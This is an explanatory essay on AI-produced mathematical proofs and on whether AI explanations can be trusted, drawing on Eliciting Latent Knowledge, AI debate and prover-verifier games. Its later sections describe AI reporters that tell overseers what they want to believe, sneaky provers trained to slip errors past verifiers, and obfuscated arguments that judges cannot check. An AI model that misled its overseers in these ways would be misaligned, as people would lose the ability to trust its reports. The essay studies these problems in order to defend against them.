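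Thurston was describing what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, since he could pass on his way of thinking once he saw that it mattered. Tao calls the insight that surrounds a proof its "penumbra". Someone who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail, which steps matter and which are routine. A machine-made proof can pass every test and still lack this insight. In a 2026 lecture, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up finding and verifying but cannot complete the other stages by themselves.

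Others disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone has explained it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers a reliably checked proof a great achievement even if nobody understands it at first. He expects researchers to study it part by part. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not regard 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for himself. Both could accept that the theorem was true, and they disagree mostly about what else something must offer to be called a proof. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, mathematicians value proofs for both the certainty they give and the understanding they convey.

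On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. They also feared that ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and pass them on.

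More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by the following week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. One medallist, Timothy Gowers, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages and may be too long for any one person to absorb. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has made a similar point about papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands only a part.

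In Buzzard's example, though, each part has someone who understands it and can answer questions about it. Alpöge's proof contained steps that no human had understood. Nguyen may still be right that groups of mathematicians will work through such proofs, as they have with long human ones. That would support the medallists' claim that the work is unfinished until mathematicians have done so.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to take a position on this question because it offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, but do not cover whether mathematicians can accept a proof they cannot follow. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", and the institute had made no decision by early December.

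### More results than readers

The medallists' letter was also about pace. Understanding AI points out that a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026, only six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Superinteressante counts 377 and Understanding AI counts 706, perhaps because one manuscript can contain several results.

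Human readers are much slower. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours because it was too complicated. Dongryul Kim, who works with Caraiani in London, discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research. Weeks later, he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Scientific American reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

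Suppose each of the 377 results needs two specialists for three weeks before other people can use the ideas. That comes to 2,262 working weeks, or about 47 years of work for one person. Mathematicians worldwide could easily find that much time, but only a few people may be able to read any particular paper. If new results arrive at a rate of $a$ a month and specialists absorb $b$ a month, the backlog after $t$ months is

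$$B(t) = B(0) + (a-b)t.$$

With 377 results waiting, 40 arriving each month and 20 absorbed, the backlog would reach 617 after a year. These rates are invented, but the backlog grows whenever the arrival rate $a$ exceeds the absorption rate $b$, so better explanations help only by raising $b$. Lean cannot raise $b$ by itself, because it speeds up checking and so removes a limit on how many results people had to read.

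AI systems may also raise $b$. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes they will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. When Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales studies an AI-written paper, he now starts by asking a machine for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. The experiments in which people remembered more when they had to produce the answer suggest that this is a good way to learn. But the machine's summary is also unchecked, and it could differ from the proof as OpenAI's paper differed from its code. Kerr can catch a mistake when the details don't fit, but someone who read only the summary could not.

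A mathematician can also choose which results to ignore. Nobody needs to understand all of OpenAI's results, just as nobody has read all the mathematics humans have published. Wiener worried about machines that act before people can criticise them, but an unread theorem does no damage. The backlog of unread results becomes more serious when people rely on results nobody understands, as Dongryul Kim might have to.

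### Convinced without learning why

Alpöge's code at least contains every reason for the theorem, however hard they are to find. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing any of the reasons.

Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that three colours are enough for a particular map, without showing him how to colour it. They repeat these steps:

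1. Alice colours the map out of Bob's sight. She shuffles the colours at random each time, so that the red regions might become blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red.
2. She covers every region with a sealed card.
3. Bob chooses two neighbouring regions, and Alice uncovers only those.
4. If the two colours differ, they start again. If they match, or if Alice has used a fourth colour, Bob has caught her cheating.

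If the map can't be coloured with three colours, at least one border is always wrong. With $m$ borders, Bob therefore has a chance of at least $1/m$ of catching Alice in each round, and the chance that she survives $k$ rounds is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^k.$$

For a map with 100 borders, 2,000 rounds reduce this to about one in 500 million.

Bob is now almost certain, but he still can't colour the map. In every round he saw two different colours chosen at random, which he could have produced himself by drawing two coloured cards from a hat. Because of the shuffling, he can't piece the colouring together from different rounds either. "Zero knowledge" formally means that Bob could have generated everything he sees without Alice's help. So he can't use his notes to convince a friend, who might suspect him of making them up.

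Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson later proved that, assuming secure encryption, the same is possible for any claim that a computer could check quickly with the full evidence. "There is a Lean proof of this theorem with at most 20 million lines" is such a claim. In principle, Anthropic could have convinced everyone that it had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without revealing anything about the argument except a limit on its length. For such a long proof, though, this might take an enormous amount of computing.

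A company might want to do this to protect a valuable method. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Outsiders could neither check the result nor learn from it. A zero-knowledge proof would have let them check it without learning anything about why it was true.

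So requiring AI systems to convince people of their conclusions, even with mathematical certainty, would not by itself give people any of the knowledge behind those conclusions. People who want that knowledge have to ask for it separately.

### Why most fields have no such checker

A proof checker works because a mathematical claim can be stated exactly, fixed rules define a valid step, and nothing outside the text can make the proof wrong. Software comes closest to meeting the same conditions. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification, although the specification may leave out something users need.

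In the case of Anna's loan, a kernel could check that the lender had added up her points correctly and that 570 is less than 600. It could not check the facts behind the points, so it would have confirmed the refusal even though she had lived in her flat for eleven years, not the eleven months used in the calculation.

In medicine, the rules are also uncertain. "This mole is a melanoma" is a claim about tissue, and no set of axioms implies it. Lean could derive the diagnosis perfectly from a doctor's rule, such as "if the edge is ragged and the spot has grown, it is a melanoma", but the rule has exceptions. A biopsy can settle a single case. To test a rule, researchers have to follow many patients, and that takes months or years however quickly an AI system can propose one.

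AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that people could verify its conclusions in other fields. After the Riemann announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). He was writing about what AI systems can achieve, but people checking the systems' conclusions face the same obstacle.

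Park proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims that an important decision depends on in a form that a machine can check. This would help wherever part of a decision is a calculation. A hospital could demand a machine-checked proof that a treatment plan never exceeds the maximum dose of any drug, and nobody would need to understand how the system produced the plan. As Park acknowledges, a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly posed question. The hospital would still need doctors to decide whether the maximum dose was right for this patient, and whether she should have the drug at all.

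## Can an explanation show that the system is not misleading us?

An explanation alone can't show that a system is not misleading us if its reader can't check what it is based on. Suppose developers reward an AI system whenever its explanations satisfy a reader. An honest system would describe what it found, while a misleading one would describe whatever the reader is likely to believe. The two descriptions have to match wherever she can check them. Where she can't, they can differ, but either will satisfy her equally, so both systems get the same reward and training favours neither.

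The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical person who asks a language model for a superintelligent insight and is delighted to hear that people he already dislikes cause all problems. He is easy to mislead, but the reviewers in Wen's experiments were more careful and still accepted many wrong answers. The argument applies even to someone who never makes a mistake about anything she can see.

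### The diamond in the vault

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose video the second model rates highest.

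Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave the camera still showing the diamond. The two videos look the same, so people rate them equally.

To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must have had some internal information about the tampering. Information that a model holds and uses but does not report is called latent knowledge. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the bad plan without understanding how it worked. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations.

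Humans could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because cameras good enough for one system may not be good enough for a more capable one. They would also prefer AI systems not to search for plans that fool people in the first place.

### Two reporters with the same score

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. They might let a weaker AI run the vault, so that anyone who watches the video can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

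| What happens | What a person watching would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and nobody could tell from the video | It is there | No | Yes |

The training cases are like those in the top three rows, and both reporters answer all of them correctly. People want the reporter for cases like the one in the bottom row, but they can't train it on those because they would mislabel them. Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter. If one such case slipped into the training data labelled "yes", the human simulator would score four out of four and the direct translator only three.

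None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate, since the predictor has already computed what happened. But they reject any training method if they can describe a consistent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning soon after systems outsmart people. They also looked for rules that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters gave the same answers in training, and concluded that none was sufficient.

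### When people learn more first

One way to get better labels is to have a trusted person run the vault and try to fool observers. She knows what she did, so she can correctly label cases the observers would get wrong. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer who considers everything a person could think of. Such a reporter would be right about every trick a human could plan but wrong about a plan that relied on physics no human knows.

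Christiano and colleagues then consider using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics, so that they keep pace with the system. This is essentially the proposal that AI systems should explain what they have found. They reply that even if the assistants were honest, training a network to acquire some knowledge may take fewer resources than doing the research to get it in a form people understand. For example, training a system that explains why each protein folds as it does could take far more computing power than training one that only predicts its shape. A developer that insisted on explanations would then need much more computing power than its competitors, and people would still not understand everything that the system trained only to predict had learned.

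This objection depends on a guess about costs, which nobody has measured in general. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions seem to have learned only a small part of what the program uses to choose its moves, but they learned it without anyone first putting its concepts into words.

### How one sentence can mislead in three ways

Suppose the network that diagnoses moles has a reporter that writes, "The edge is ragged and the colour is uneven." The dermatologist can see that both statements are true of the mole, but they might still mislead her about why the network gave it a high score.

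The sentence could be false. The score might depend on surgical ink, and the network's activations might contain that information, while the reporter writes what a dermatologist would expect to read. This could happen without any plan to deceive her, if the reporter had simply learned which sentences people approve of.

The explanation could also give reasons that are true but unrepresentative. The edge and the colour might both have raised the score, while the mole's small size and lack of change over five years lowered it. If the reporter mentions only the edge and the colour, the dermatologist will think the case is much clearer than it is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found the same problem in arguments between people, where a dishonest debater could make correct claims that together gave a false impression. The opponent had to choose one claim to attack, and none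 of them was false. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that the opponent could also dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion.

Or the reporter might be translating honestly into concepts that do not fit. The network could be responding to a pattern that dermatologists have never named, for which "ragged edge" is the nearest phrase. In the vault, people think of the diamond as being "on its stand" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor might record what is at every point in the room. That translation is easy, because a program can find the diamond's position and look up which phrase covers it. In the worst case, though, nothing inside the best predictor corresponds to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from aliens. People might recognise themselves in it within a few years, but they would still need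 a way to establish that they had matched the code to the right things.

An engineer can expose the lie by removing the ink from the photograph and running the network again, and a critic can expose the selection by pointing out the mole's size and history. The poor translation is harder to detect, because if the engineer smooths the edge in the photograph, she may also remove the unnamed pattern, and the lower score will seem to confirm the explanation.

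### One AI against another

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system criticise the first in front of a human judge. The critic earns a reward for showing the judge what she missed, so the first system's explanation has to withstand criticism as well as satisfy her.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long computer program written by an AI. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The AI defends the function by tracing the calculation, and the critic replies that the trace misdescribes a piece of outside software. The AI cites the manual, and the critic objects that the manual describes a different version from the one in use. The judge could never have read the whole program, but she only has to look up which version is installed.

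The original proposal included a proof that a judge who can check only small steps could settle very large problems through debate, provided that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they can explore only part of the argument and have to choose the right part.

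Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found, provides a simple illustration. One debater claims that it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. His opponent can prove that a factor exists, so she knows that one of his claims is false. To say which one, she would have to know which side of that size the factor is on, and if she could reliably tell that for any size, she could find the factor.

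A judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, since factorising is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, she sees nothing to distinguish the argument from a sound one. Honest debaters also lose when judges are slightly unsure of everything. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them hold.

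Tacit knowledge makes the problem worse. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over many examples, and debate mainly checks the first kind. They think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more than they could prove to a layperson in steps she can verify. An expert's argument may be short only because it uses concepts the expert trusts from experience. For example, a dermatologist who sees that a mole looks wrong could easily be right but lose the debate.

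Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that debates between people did not help judges with little time in a 2022 study. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In 2024, debates between language models trained only to persuade also helped non-expert judges. The questions in these studies were mostly about a story that the debaters could quote and the judge had not read. Checking a quotation is much easier than checking an argument that relies on unfamiliar ideas.

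### Making the author find the mistake

In the RSA-2048 example, the critic loses because she has to say where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this burden with a new set of rules for a debate between a prover and an estimator, both AI systems:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
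3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and states whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

The prover earns points for correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low, and earns more when the error is larger. Suppose it offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a probability of 75%. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is too low by only 25 percentage points. If the prover repeats this at the next two levels, the error shrinks to about 6 percentage points and then to less than 2. The prover therefore earns little from an argument whose flaw neither system can find.

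An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then for some fairly small number $\rho$,

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. Errors would have to overturn about a quarter of the favourable studies to change the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If there were 60 studies and the conclusion instead required all 60 to be right, $\rho$ would be 60.

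Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover can find a stable argument made of subclaims it can answer, training that reaches the game's equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. If the prover can't find one, an honest estimator can still win on average by doubting the subclaims, and it doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to do so. The judge would then reject some true conclusions, which is safer than accepting false ones. Most mathematical proofs are unstable, since one wrong step ruins them, so they suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean.

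This is progress on the problem that Barnes and Christiano found, but so far it is only a theorem. The guarantee concerns averages, so a dermatologist could not rely on it for a single patient. The bound on the estimator's work also contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, and three of the six authors had to correct the error in its main theorem. The rules also don't help if the judge makes systematic mistakes, or if the prover's knowledge doesn't divide into subclaims that anyone can state.

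### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this for school mathematics with a strong model, the prover, and a verifier whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for solutions the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The incorrect solutions went into the verifier's next round of training, so it seldom accepted the same mistake twice.

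In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and gave her father's age as 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

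OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compares this method with training the prover only to get the right answer. The second approach made the model more accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. When training included the verifier, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as before training, but the model gained only half as much accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also got worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

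It is encouraging that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. But the researchers could reward the helpful role for being right only because they knew every answer, which puts their training data in the top three rows of the vault table. For questions that nobody can answer, they have to hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over. They also acknowledge that the method suits only conclusions that people can justify in words. Their example of one that people can't justify this way is recognising a face, which was also Polanyi's example.

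Later work suggests developers may be able to avoid the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for a weak verifier. The original solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. The models were small and old, and the single model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

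They call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% did. The translator could meet this standard with an argument unrelated to how the solver worked. That would be harmless for a school maths problem, but it would not help a dermatologist who wants to know whether ink influenced a diagnosis.

### Evidence from outside the explanation

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the AI chess tutor, say their interactive method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with potentially deceptive models. A tutor that chooses what to explain may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive one may try to mislead its pupil. They suggest testing such a model with "open-model surgery", which nobody had tried at the time. Researchers would change parts of the network while the model explains what is happening to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery.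 A misleading model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers can measure for themselves.

A small calculation shows why such evidence matters. Suppose the owner of the vault believes with probability $h$ that her reporter is a direct translator, and otherwise takes it to be a human simulator. It answers that the diamond is there. Both reporters would give this answer if the diamond were safe, but if a thief had taken it undetectably, only the human simulator would. Her odds that the diamond is safe therefore rise by a factor of

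$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{stolen})} = \frac{1}{1-h}.$$

If she starts out 90% sure that the diamond is safe and gives the reporter an even chance of being honest, the answer makes her about 95% sure. If she is certain that the reporter is a human simulator, she stays at 90%. A longer or clearer explanation doesn't help if an honest reporter and a human simulator would both have written it, because it doesn't change $h$.

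A separate test can help even if she doesn't trust the reporter at all. Suppose an inspection detects tampering 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that there was no tampering rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and she goes from 90% to almost 98% sure.

She can also raise $h$ by testing the reporter on cases that a reader would get wrong but whose answers she can find out. Medicine has many such cases. For example, a biopsy can show that a mole was harmless although every dermatologist who saw the photograph thought it was dangerous. A reporter that imitates dermatologists would fail on these cases, which developers could also use in training. For questions about the network itself, engineers can get labels by experiment, as Li, Guo and colleagues did when they trained models to predict the effect of removing a hint. The argument from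 the vault has much less force wherever people can find the truth without relying on what a reader believes, and it doesn't apply at all to a theorem with a machine-checked proof.

Tools that read a model's activations could add another kind of evidence, though a tool trained on human guesses may repeat them. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up work, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish cases in which a model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. An alarm based on this method would alert people that a familiar prediction had an unusual cause, without having to explain the difference, and they could then send someone to look.

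Such evidence stays independent only if developers keep some of it out of training. If a hospital gives the developer all its biopsied cases, it has none left to test whether the reporter learned to describe moles or memorized the answers to those cases. The hospital also has no such evidence for some of its most important questions, such as whether a new treatment plan will harm patients in ten years.
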